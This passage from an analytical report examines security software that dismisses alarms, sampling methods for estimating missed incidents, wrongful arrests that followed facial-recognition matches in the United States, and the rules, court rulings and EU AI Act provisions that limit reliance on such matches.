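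The first reviewer appears to have made a commission error, perhaps understandably, since the image seemed to show a gun at a school. The second reviewer got it right, but the alert had reached someone who could summon the police without going through the security department, and the cancellation didn't reach her in time. This is the same problem as the uncorrected shift report in the hospital example.

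The district's superintendent said the software had done its job, which was to prompt people to take a look. That is a reasonable description of the software's role, but the arrangement as a whole is less reassuring, because the student was handcuffed after a person had correctly decided that he was unarmed.

A principal who thinks a student has a gun can't be expected to wait long for a second opinion, because if the gun is real, people could die during the delay. A cancellation of such an alert has to reach everyone who received the alert, and just as quickly. The casino had no such reason to rush, since taking another hour to check whether a departing guest had once fallen asleep there could have done little harm.

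### Alarms that software dismisses

In all three incidents, someone could question the alert, but some products now dismiss alarms before anyone sees them. Security Business' *The Machine That Watches Everything* (2026) profiles one from Ambient.ai, whose case tool writes narratives. The software connects to a site's cameras and door systems and checks door alarms against the video. "We can tell you these three alarms are real; everything else is false," says founder Shikhar Shrestha.

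One customer, the software company ServiceNow, has put more than 240,000 alarms through the system, which automatically cleared 94% of them, or about 225,000. The reported saving was $500,000 in labour, a little over $2 for each cleared alarm. Security Business doesn't report how many of the cleared alarms were real. If the software was wrong about one in 1,000, it dismissed about 225 real events. Most would probably have been minor, such as an employee following a colleague through a door without using a badge, but a thief might get in the same way.

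Dismissing an alarm is a conclusion, because the site then sends nobody in response. Having software do it is near the top of the scale of automation described earlier. A security team can truthfully say that a human reviews every alert even when software makes most of its decisions, if "every alert" means the 6% of alarms the software didn't dismiss.

Shrestha mainly argues that the alternative to automatic dismissal is worse. He says that organisations with 50 or more cameras have almost nobody watching them live, and that staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. If he is right, the software is dismissing alarms that a guard would have ignored anyway, so a few hundred wrong dismissals in 225,000 could be a large improvement. This seems to me the strongest case for automatic dismissal, and the research on operators' attention supports it.

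But the comparison needs a number for each side. A supplier that knows how many alarms its software cleared, but not how many of those were real, can't show that it does better than a tired guard. Shrestha also says that several models analyse the same event from different perspectives, so one might identify an apparent weapon as a toy gun. That should catch some errors, but it will catch fewer of those caused by the picture itself, because a pillar that hides the second person going through a door hides them from every model.

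Software that chooses which cameras appear on the operator's screens makes a similar judgement less visibly. An operator responsible for 175 cameras can't watch them all, so the feeds have to be selected somehow, and the operator's own habits may be a poor guide. But if the software picks six feeds, it in effect treats the other 169 as unimportant for now. Even a fully attentive operator can't see an incident on one of those.

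### Estimating what the software missed

A security team can estimate how many real incidents its software dismisses by having people review a random sample of the dismissed alarms. Suppose a site has 10,600 alarms in a month. The software dismisses 10,000 and passes 600 to operators, who find that 40 are real. The team then watches the clips from 500 randomly chosen dismissed alarms and finds two real incidents.

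Two in 500 is 0.4%, and 0.4% of 10,000 is 40. The software probably dismissed about as many real incidents as it passed on, so the site has been seeing only about half of them. Nobody could have learned this by checking the 600 alerts.

The estimate is rough because it is based on two clips. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for missed incidents for each result.

| Cleared alarms reviewed | Real incidents found | Estimated total missed in 10,000 | Plausible range |
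|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 70 |
| 500 | 2 | 40 | about 5 to 140 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 40 | about 17 to 80 |

Even if reviewers find no real incidents in 500 dismissed clips, the software could still have dismissed more real incidents than the 40 it passed on. A bigger sample reduces this uncertainty. Reviewing 2,000 clips at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours, which is modest for a system that saves a team from checking 10,000 alarms.

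The people reviewing the sample will miss things too. If they noticed only half of the real incidents, as participants did in Donald and colleagues' study, the true number the software missed would be nearer 80 than 40. Reviewers should do better than that with short clips and frequent breaks. But knowing that the software dismissed every clip may influence them, as labels on pairs of faces influenced volunteers. Mixing in some of the alarms that the software passed on, without identifying them, would reduce this problem and make real incidents less rare in the sample.

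A team can also sample more heavily where it expects mistakes, as long as it estimates the misses for each group separately. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared alarms came from dark car parks and 9,000 from well-lit corridors, and reviewers watch 250 of each. They find five real incidents in the car parks and none in the corridors. Five in 250 is 2%, so the estimate is 20 missed incidents in the car parks and none in the corridors. Treating the 500 clips as one random sample would give 100, five times too many.

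Sampling works much less well for footage that never triggered an alarm, because there is so much of it. A hundred cameras record 144,000 minutes of video a day. If the software missed five one-minute incidents, a reviewer who watched 1,000 randomly chosen minutes, or nearly 17 hours of video, would have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of them.

For this kind of footage, it is better to start from incidents discovered another way, such as through a stock count or a complaint, and check whether the software flagged them. If a shop knows of 20 thefts that happened on camera and the software flagged 12, the software missed 40% of them. The true figure could be higher, because the list leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. A team can avoid this problem by staging incidents, for example by having colleagues climb the fence 50 times, on different nights and in different clothes, and counting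 the alerts.

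## How unchecked leads became arrests

A live alert can lead an officer to a suspect within minutes. A search of recorded images usually leads to an arrest more slowly, and several people have a chance to stop it. In the United States, someone chooses the picture to search with, someone runs the search and picks a candidate, and an investigator compares the candidate with the footage or shows photographs to a witness. The investigator then swears to the evidence in an application for an arrest warrant. Prosecutors often review the application, and a judge has to sign the warrant. In two recent cases, from North Dakota and Florida, none of these people caught the mistaken identification.

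### The face on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police searched for the face on one of the cards with Clearview AI, whose software compares a face with billions of photographs copied from the internet. According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the department said Clearview found "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

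West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo police. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, later said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. He noted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the photo on a fake ID doesn't necessarily show the person using it.

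A better algorithm wouldn't have prevented this mistake. The picture on the fake ID was reasonable to search with, because a fake ID has to look roughly like its user, but it might have shown either the thief or a stranger who resembled her. If it showed a stranger, a perfect search would have returned the stranger's name, so only the bank footage could show who had stood at the counter.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people*, a Fargo detective did compare Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect, and concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the thief. Lipps's public defender, Jay Greenwood, told the radio station KFGO that the checking "kind of ended at that".

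Lipps says she looks nothing like the thief. The website Attack of the Fanboy reports her claim that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage doesn't. If the footage clearly shows a bare neck, that difference should have outweighed the similarities, because a face search is bound to return someone with a similar face.

### Two police forces, one lead

West Fargo police had the same lead and charged nobody. In KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, Chief Pete Nielsen said that his detectives didn't have enough evidence and that an agency receiving a lead has to decide for itself whether to bring charges. Lipps's lawsuit claims that a West Fargo investigator reviewed her as a potential suspect and declined to issue a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

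The two forces used the same software but were investigating different thefts, and Fargo may have had evidence that West Fargo lacked, so the detectives may not be the only reason the cases went differently. Zibolski told Sottile that his investigators had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". Sottile found it unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes.

Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who sought the warrant, in September 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and Heck deny in their answer that he presented her as positively identified, failed to investigate further, or misrepresented the search results in his sworn statements. They say investigators used facial recognition alongside other methods. They acknowledge that Fargo police had no formal written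 policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

The prosecutor's office reviewed the case, and a judge signed the warrant on 1 July 2025. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting four children. She stayed in custody for 163 days, until Christmas Eve. By her account, she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail, where nobody interviewed her. Fargo police first spoke to her in December.

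The reasons for the long detention are also in dispute. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department that someone it wanted was in custody. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen an email notifying several North Dakota officers of her arrest, dated the same day. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in Tennessee involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all 163 days.

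Bank records that placed Lipps in Tennessee at the time of the thefts led to her release. On 12 December prosecutors told the detective that the defence had produced the records, and eleven days later the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. Lipps lost her home, car and other belongings while she was in jail, according to the lawsuit.

Fargo's account of the search changed after the case became public. The department first said its detectives had used a tool from the state intelligence centre. It also insisted that it used the right safeguards, a week before Zibolski acknowledged mistakes. Zibolski said his department's leaders hadn't known that West Fargo owned such software, but West Fargo says Fargo had made "numerous requests" to use it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Both statements could be true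 if detectives made the requests without telling their superiors.

In March 2026 Fargo finally sent its surveillance pictures to the state centre, which returned other possible suspects. Under a new policy, Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers should submit all the images from an incident, which addresses the original mistake. But the police haven't formally cleared Lipps. Prosecutors can still refile the dismissed charges, and Zibolski declined to apologize to her because "we still don't know who's involved and who's not involved". The city has since asked a federal judge to throw out her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

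### A 93% match in Florida

In the Florida case, the investigator collected evidence that pointed away from his suspect and sought a warrant anyway, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. The complaint gives one side of a lawsuit that no court has decided. Many of its claims are made "upon information and belief", meaning that the lawyers believe them but can't yet prove them.

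In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A police officer watched the restaurant's footage and photographed the computer screen with his phone. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lawyers believe police searched with these phone pictures, although the original video was available.

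A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search for the local police and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." The lawyers believe he didn't tell the police how many other people the software had returned or how they had scored. Those details could matter because one system available to him held 38.5 million images in 2022. If he used it, even a false match rate of one in 10 million would produce about four wrong candidates on average.

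The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, called Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying he was looking at the mugshot and the footage, and telling him, "I'm convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell left the call out of both his case file and his warrant application.

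O'Connell also asked for number-plate records for Dillon's two vehicles. Cameras had not recorded either vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is weak evidence that Dillon was not there, since he could have come in someone else's car or taken a route without cameras. But the restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone living 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the warrant application mentioned neither the plate search nor the regular visits.

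Those visits also offered a way to find the right man. Older footage might have shown his face more clearly. He hadn't ordered at the counter, so the lawyers think he used the restaurant's app, which would have linked the order to a payment method, phone number or email address. As far as they know, nobody asked McDonald's for the records.

The file then sat untouched for more than six months. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

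Afterwards, the Jacksonville Beach police said that prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The sheriff whose office had supplied the "93% match" said he would probably throw out an officer who brought him a face match as grounds for an arrest. Nielsen had similarly left the receiving agencies to decide how much weight to give his department's leads. Each position is reasonable by itself, but together they allow an agency to assume that another one will check the lead.

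### Why the lineup repeats the match

Dillon's warrant application included what looked like separate evidence. An officer had shown the manager six photographs, and she chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

In a photo lineup, police put the suspect's picture among "fillers", photos of people they know are innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, this is supposed to show that the witness remembers him from the crime. The fillers protect an innocent suspect by giving a mistaken witness other people to choose.

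A face search undermines this protection. The software picks someone because he looks like the offender, and police then choose fillers who look like the suspect. Even an innocent suspect will therefore probably resemble the offender more than any of the fillers do, which gives the witness a good reason to pick him whether or not he is guilty.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the suspect is guilty before the lineup, as for the average candidate in the earlier face search example, and that a witness will pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. An innocent suspect found through an ordinary tip may look no more like the offender than the five fillers do, so a witness who always chooses someone would pick him one time in six. Assume that a witness would pick an innocent suspect found through a face search 60% of the time.

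| Source of the suspect | Witness picks him if guilty | Witness picks him if innocent | Chance he is guilty once picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tip | 70% | 17% | 43% |
| Face search | 70% | 60% | 17% |

A witness's choice of the suspect nearly triples the chance that police have the right man if they found him through a tip, but raises it only from 15% to 17% if they found him through a face search. In both cases, the police officer sees a witness confidently pointing at the suspect.

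The ACLU argues that such a choice "merely repeats" the match. That is slightly too strong as a general rule, because a witness may remember something the camera didn't record. The manager said she had seen the man several times, which should have made her a better witness than most. But more than two months had passed, and she had been busy working during the incident. Police never showed photographs to the girl, who had spoken with him.

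In Christopher Gatlin's case in St. Louis, police searched with a blurred picture of someone in a mask, and a detective then steered the witness during the photo lineup. A witness has less to remember about a masked attacker, so a hint can have more influence.

The standard police remedy for steering is to have the lineup run by an officer who doesn't know which picture is the suspect's. This might have protected Gatlin, but it doesn't help when the suspect is a look-alike, because the bias is in the photographs rather than the officer's manner. In Dillon's case, someone other than the lead investigator showed the pictures.

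An officer's comparison has the same weakness as a witness's. The detective in Fargo decided that Lipps resembled the thief, but software had already selected Lipps for that resemblance. Police in England arrested a man named Choudhury after facial recognition wrongly flagged him in a burglary investigation. Even two checks by eye, as on the Police National Database, may not help if the same resemblance misleads both people.

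### What police records show

A Washington Post review published in January 2025 suggests that skipping the check is more than a rare lapse by individual officers. Reporters examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of their facial recognition use and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

The two-thirds figure is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that made one arrest from an unchecked lead counts the same as one that makes them every week. If the software is good and the picture is clear, many of the people arrested were probably guilty, but police arrested them on evidence that would have been just as persuasive against the wrong person.

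The 23 departments also weren't a random sample. Departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than others, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere. Officers may also have had other evidence that they didn't record, in which case the review overstates the problem. Even then, the finding would be hard to dismiss, because a supervisor reading the file couldn't have seen the missing evidence.

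### Sixteen known wrongful arrests

In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project said there had been at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The ACLU had counted 15 in July. In more than half of those 15, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup.

A case can take years to join the list. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, but his case didn't become public until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Even a careful count at the end of 2023 would have missed both, and today's count presumably misses others for the same reason.

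To get onto the list, an innocent person has to be cleared, find out that police used facial recognition, and tell someone who will publicize it. An innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never appear. Someone whom police questioned and released without mentioning the software won't appear either. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says police sometimes intentionally avoid making notes about their use of AI.

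Even a lawsuit may not settle whether a case belongs on the list. In 2021 police in Minnesota arrested 19-year-old Kylese Perryman over a carjacking and robbery and held him for five days. His work time sheets and phone data supported his claim that he was elsewhere. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports his lawyers' complaint about conflicting accounts. In one, the county's analysts identified him through facial recognition. In the other, the pictures weren't clear enough for facial recognition. A detective also compared the photographs by eye, so the detective may have made the original error.

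The ACLU's complaint doesn't name Perryman or Jason Killinger, whose false match came from a casino. It does name Willie Lynch, whom Florida police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. Lynch maintained that the software had picked the wrong man. He wanted records to challenge the match but didn't get them. The total could be slightly higher or lower depending on which of these three cases are counted.

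None of this gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many searches American police ran, how many led to arrests, and how many of those arrests were of the wrong person. Nobody records all the searches or all the errors. Defenders of the technology can get a tiny rate by dividing 16 by an enormous number of searches, but that rate would be misleading even if the count of 16 were complete, because most searches don't lead to an arrest. Critics can't show that the true count is in the hundreds either.

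The number of known cases is best read as a minimum. The cases themselves are more informative, because they show which checks failed.

### Careless policing or trust in software

Many of these arrests look like ordinary bad police work. Witnesses picked the wrong people from lineups long before computers could compare faces. Detectives have always been supposed to check evidence like Lipps's bank records and Dillon's scar. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski acknowledged "steps we overlooked" and called the case "a big training issue". The ACLU's complaint against the Florida officer also has a section on his past disciplinary problems.

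Automation bias is harder to prove. In Dillon's case, the complaint describes something closer to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The investigator did seem to defer to the software, since he heard "93%" and soon announced that he was convinced, but he was also relying on his own look at the pictures. When the plate readers, another automated system, failed to support his theory, he left their result out of the warrant application. An officer who simply deferred to machines would have taken both results seriously.

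The Lipps case is ambiguous too. If Zibolski is right, the detectives misunderstood which picture West Fargo had used in its search. They may have trusted the software too much, but they could have made the same mistake with a lead from another detective. In the face-matching experiments, people gave a human's verdict about as much weight as a computer's.

The distances between suspects and crime scenes may be the best evidence for automation bias. If an anonymous caller had named a woman 1,200 miles away as the Fargo bank thief, a detective would probably have asked how the caller knew and whether she had ever visited. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. A software match may seem to need less explanation than a tip because it comes with a face. But this is a guess about how the same detectives would have treated a tip.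 Testing it would require comparing how often police check leads from software and leads from people, including the leads that turned out to be right.

Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that "it's not just a technology problem, it's a technology and people problem". This seems right. Nobody checked the leads, which was careless, and the software had picked out people with no connection to the crime or the place. Before face search, a careless detective would often have suspected innocent people too, but mostly ones who lived nearby, knew the victim or had a local record, so Lipps would never have been a suspect.

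Blaming the detective doesn't excuse the tool. A department that knows some of its officers skip checks should expect more harm from a search that can return almost anyone with a photograph online.

### When a face search helped

The wrongful arrests don't show that police should ignore face matches. Even if a fair number of the 2,126 identifications the Metropolitan Police made using facial recognition were wrong, the rest would include many people officers might not have found otherwise.

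In 2018, a gunman killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland. Police had a suspect in custody who wouldn't identify himself, so they searched a state image database and got his name. He later pleaded guilty. A false match would have caused confusion, but it wouldn't have sent officers to a stranger's house, because police already had the suspect and needed only his name. The evidence of his guilt came from the scene.

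Face search has also cleared someone. Florida prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a crash that killed his friend. Conlyn said he had been the passenger. A passer-by who had pulled him from the wreck could have confirmed this, but nobody had recorded the man's name. Conlyn's lawyer found the passer-by by running his picture from police body-camera footage through Clearview, whose software later led police to Lipps. The man said Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case.

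If Clearview had returned the wrong man, he could have said that he wasn't there. Lipps said the same thing, but only after she was in jail.

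## Rules that limit AI to supplying leads

Several of the police forces involved in wrongful arrests already had a written rule against relying on a face match alone. Under Orlando's police policy, a match is an investigative lead, not a positive identification or *probable cause*, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest or a search warrant. Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice campaign group, quotes the policy in an account of Beau Burgess's arrest. Orlando officers ran a face search that relied on a decades-old mugshot, then put Burgess in a photo lineup, where a hotel employee picked him. His timecard showed that he had been at work 70 miles away.

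The policy also requires officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination". An officer can meet this requirement by looking at the two pictures and agreeing with the software, but people are very bad at this check when the software has picked a look-alike.

### What each kind of rule demands

| Rule | What the investigator has to do | How a false match can still lead to an arrest |
|---|---|---|
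| A match is only a lead | Nothing specific | An officer compares the pictures and calls that verification |
| No arrest from a match alone | Find one more piece of evidence, of any kind | A witness picks the look-alike from a lineup |
| Corroboration of a stated kind | Find evidence that doesn't derive from the match | That evidence is also wrong, or weak |
| A second reviewer | Get another person to confirm the match | The same resemblance misleads both people |
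| Disclosure | Tell the judge or the defence about the search | The judge signs anyway, or the defence finds out after months of detention |

American states combine these rules in different ways. In *The Face of Criminality*, Allison Jones (2026) sorts state laws into types, including those that address probable cause and those that limit searches to serious or violent crimes. She proposes regulating the technology through special warrants. A warrant requirement could stop police from searching for trivial reasons, but a judge who approves a search in advance can't know whether it will return the right person.

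Two Florida bills of 2026 would have barred police from putting someone found by facial recognition in a lineup unless they had a separate reason to suspect that person, but neither bill received a hearing. Robert Dillon's lineup would probably have been illegal under that rule.

Maryland passed a law on police facial recognition searches in 2024, but David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland complains that the state won't specify what further investigation a match requires. In Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error* (2026), he blames that reluctance for the arrest of Kimberlee Williams. His complaint seems fair, but police arrested Williams in 2021, before the law passed, so her case isn't evidence of how well the law works.

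The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy covers the software as well as the officer. It allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and that meet a minimum accuracy for every demographic group. The template leaves the percentage blank. A police force that set the minimum at 99% would still need to ask what kind of photographs NIST had used.

### Detroit's nine searches

Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 and have tightened their rules twice. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* describes the 2019 policy, which limited searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions and banned surveillance of protests. The policy also prohibited arrests based solely on a match.

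Police arrested Porcha Woodruff under that policy in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Facial recognition had matched her to petrol-station video from a carjacking, and the victim then picked her photograph from a lineup. The match wasn't the sole basis for the arrest, so the officers may have complied with the policy as written.

In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to settle with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face search. Insurance Journal reports that under new rules that came from the settlement, Detroit police won't make an arrest based on a photo lineup generated from a face search. This closes the gap that Woodruff's case exposed. Officers now need other evidence, such as a phone record or stolen goods.

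Detroit's face searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. One of the nine produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes the fall partly to the lawsuits and the settlement, though the decline began before the settlement.

Fewer searches give the software fewer chances to misidentify someone. If the risk per search stayed the same, cutting searches by 91% would also cut the expected number of wrongful arrests by 91%. That reduction would benefit people who would otherwise have been arrested, but it would come from using the tool less, so it wouldn't be evidence that the remaining searches are safer.

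Nine searches are far too few to show that. The search that led to Woodruff's arrest was one of 100 in 2023. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be a 91% chance (0.99⁹) of nine searches producing none, even if the checks had not improved. The single lead does not show that a case was solved, and the low yield could mean that operators now reject doubtful candidates, had bad pictures, or were unlucky.

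Nobody seems to have counted the violent crimes that more searches might have solved. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, is happy for the tool to be a "last resort". Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how many more offenders the police would have found otherwise, which can't be worked out from the number of searches.

A lead-only rule doesn't by itself make searches rare. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, Robert Swanson, the police chief of Middleburg Heights, says a match is "not evidence" and only gives direction. His suburb of 15,000 people ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for theft. That is about 150 times as many as Detroit, whose police also say a match is just a lead. The comparison exaggerates the number of investigations, because officers may run several searches for one case and also run some for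 other agencies.

### Alain Osorio and the "investigative tools"

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest lawsuit go ahead on the basis that an officer had ignored a rule that a match is only a lead.

*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account in the Argentine legal publication Diario Judicial, describes a case in Florence, Kentucky, where a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank on 30 August 2024. The bank's cameras recorded his face clearly, and Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a still through facial recognition software. The software linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer then swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man in the video.

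Police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, though another report dates the arrest to 2024. He spent about two weeks in custody, and a grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Under Florence's own policy, a face match couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the US Constitution also forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

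Kilmer had a warrant, which usually defeats a claim of false arrest unless the officer obtained it by deliberately or recklessly misleading the judge about something that mattered. Meredith found that, without the references to investigative tools and matching pictures, Kilmer's statement described a crime but gave no reason to connect Osorio with it.

Kilmer also claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying only on facial recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith replied that some conduct is obviously unlawful even without such a case. He compared this reliance to a detective picking suspects with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and then telling a judge that he used "investigative tools". Meredith conceded that the software was probably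 more reliable than the toy, but said that trusting either without question was much the same.

The ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did any of this. He had asked for judgment on the written claims alone, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer did no meaningful checking and misled the judge at least recklessly. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can claim immunity again if the evidence shows that he did more checking than the lawsuit alleges.

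It is also unclear how far the principle would protect a convincing look-alike. According to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but they had different features, head shapes, haircuts and skin tones. Meredith thought these differences made the failure more obvious. If the software had returned a near-double, an officer could say that he compared the pictures carefully and sincerely believed they showed the same person. A court might count that as independent judgement, even though the comparison would add very little corroboration.

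### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In August 2025, federal judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared her arrest warrant. Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" and wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", a passage the ACLU later quoted in an Ohio case. But she held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer hadn't immediately known of evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

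The lineup is an important difference between the two cases. The ACLU (2024) argued in Woodruff's case that an identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive, and a witness's choice after such a search may add very little to the match. But that choice can give the officer a much better legal defence than a face match would. Osorio's detective had no such witness, at least on the facts alleged.

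So the two rulings don't necessarily conflict. Courts in these lawsuits ask whether the officer had enough evidence and told the truth about it, and an officer can meet that standard and still arrest the wrong person. A department that wants to prevent such arrests needs a stricter rule than the one courts use to decide whether its officers have to pay damages.

### What the judge in Cleveland didn't know

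The dispute in Qeyeon Tolbert's case is whether police should have told a judge where their lead came from. Nobody has shown that the software picked the wrong man. A gunman shot and killed someone on a Cleveland street in February 2024, and police searched Tolbert's flat six days after they found the body. They recovered a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

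Two separate inferences connected Tolbert with the shooting. Detectives had video of the gunman but no name. On 20 February, while watching a live camera near the scene, they saw a man whose clothes, build, hair and walk resembled the gunman's. They got clearer pictures of him from a shop and sent them to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview's face-search software. The search could suggest that the man in the shop was Tolbert, but it had no bearing on whether he was the gunman.

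The detective's sworn statement said that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect, but didn't mention facial recognition. According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search had returned eight photographs, two of which showed Tolbert. A judge who read the statement could easily have thought that someone had recognised the gunman.

The search report carried a disclaimer telling investigators to treat the results as leads, verify them independently, and not share the report outside their agency or use the results in "any court filing". These restrictions were presumably meant to stop anyone from presenting a match as proof. But an officer who obeyed them completely would hide the search from the judge who had to decide whether the lead was good enough. A better disclaimer would require the officer to disclose the match and its limits.

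In January 2025 the trial judge excluded everything police had found in the flat, and compared the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that order in September because the judge hadn't made the findings that the law requires (*State v. Tolbert*, 2025). He had to decide whether the detective made a false statement deliberately or recklessly and, if so, whether the rest still justified a search once that statement was removed. The appeal court also wanted him to consider whether the detective had presented a significant inference as a fact.

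Prosecutors may have a good argument at the second stage. Police had watched the gunman run towards Tolbert's building, and on 20 February they saw the man from the shop go in and out of its front entrance. Those observations might have justified the search even without his name. Tolbert's lawyers reply that the video never showed the gunman entering the building, and that it showed him going into and out of a different address that night, which the statement also left out.

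Prosecutors then appealed a second time. In April 2026 the ACLU and its allies filed a brief supporting suppression, and Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026) reported in June that the appeal was still pending. The September 2025 decision settled what the trial judge had to consider, but not whether police must tell a judge about a face search.

Disclosure to the defence is a separate duty. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the face search in his case. Such orders help only defendants who know that a search took place. The ACLU's brief cites a 2024 *Washington Post* review of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the face recognition software. Tolbert could challenge the warrant because prosecutors eventually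 handed over the report.

Disclosing the search in the application also lets the judge ask how many people it returned, how good the picture was and what else connects this person with the crime. These questions take a few minutes and might have prevented some of the arrests described earlier.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has different rules for live and recorded footage. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or a suspect in a listed serious crime. Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system.

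Article 26(10) puts the same limit on decisions after searches of recordings. Police who use such a search to find a particular suspect also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption would cover many ordinary CCTV searches in which police have an image of a face but no name, and these searches can make a suspect of someone the police didn't know.

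The word "solely" has the same weakness as Detroit's 2019 policy, because the Act doesn't specify what else the police need. A lineup of look-alikes might be enough unless courts or national laws require more.

Article 14(5) goes further for systems that identify people remotely. The user can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The earlier illustration of 450 right names and 2,500 wrong ones shows how much separate checks matter. Suppose each reviewer accepts 72% of the right names and 25% of the wrong ones, as Howard and colleagues' volunteers did with pairs labelled "same".

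| Check | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 324 | 625 | 34% |
| Two reviewers whose errors are unrelated | 233 | 156 | 60% |
| Two reviewers who always agree | 324 | 625 | 34% |

Two people looking at the same look-alike will probably get a result between those in the last two rows of the table. They will do worse if the second person knows what the first decided. Even in the table's best result, four in every ten names are wrong, so a second opinion on the face cannot replace evidence from outside the picture.

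EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Private companies get no such exemption, so a stadium that lawfully used one of these systems could face a stricter rule than the police.

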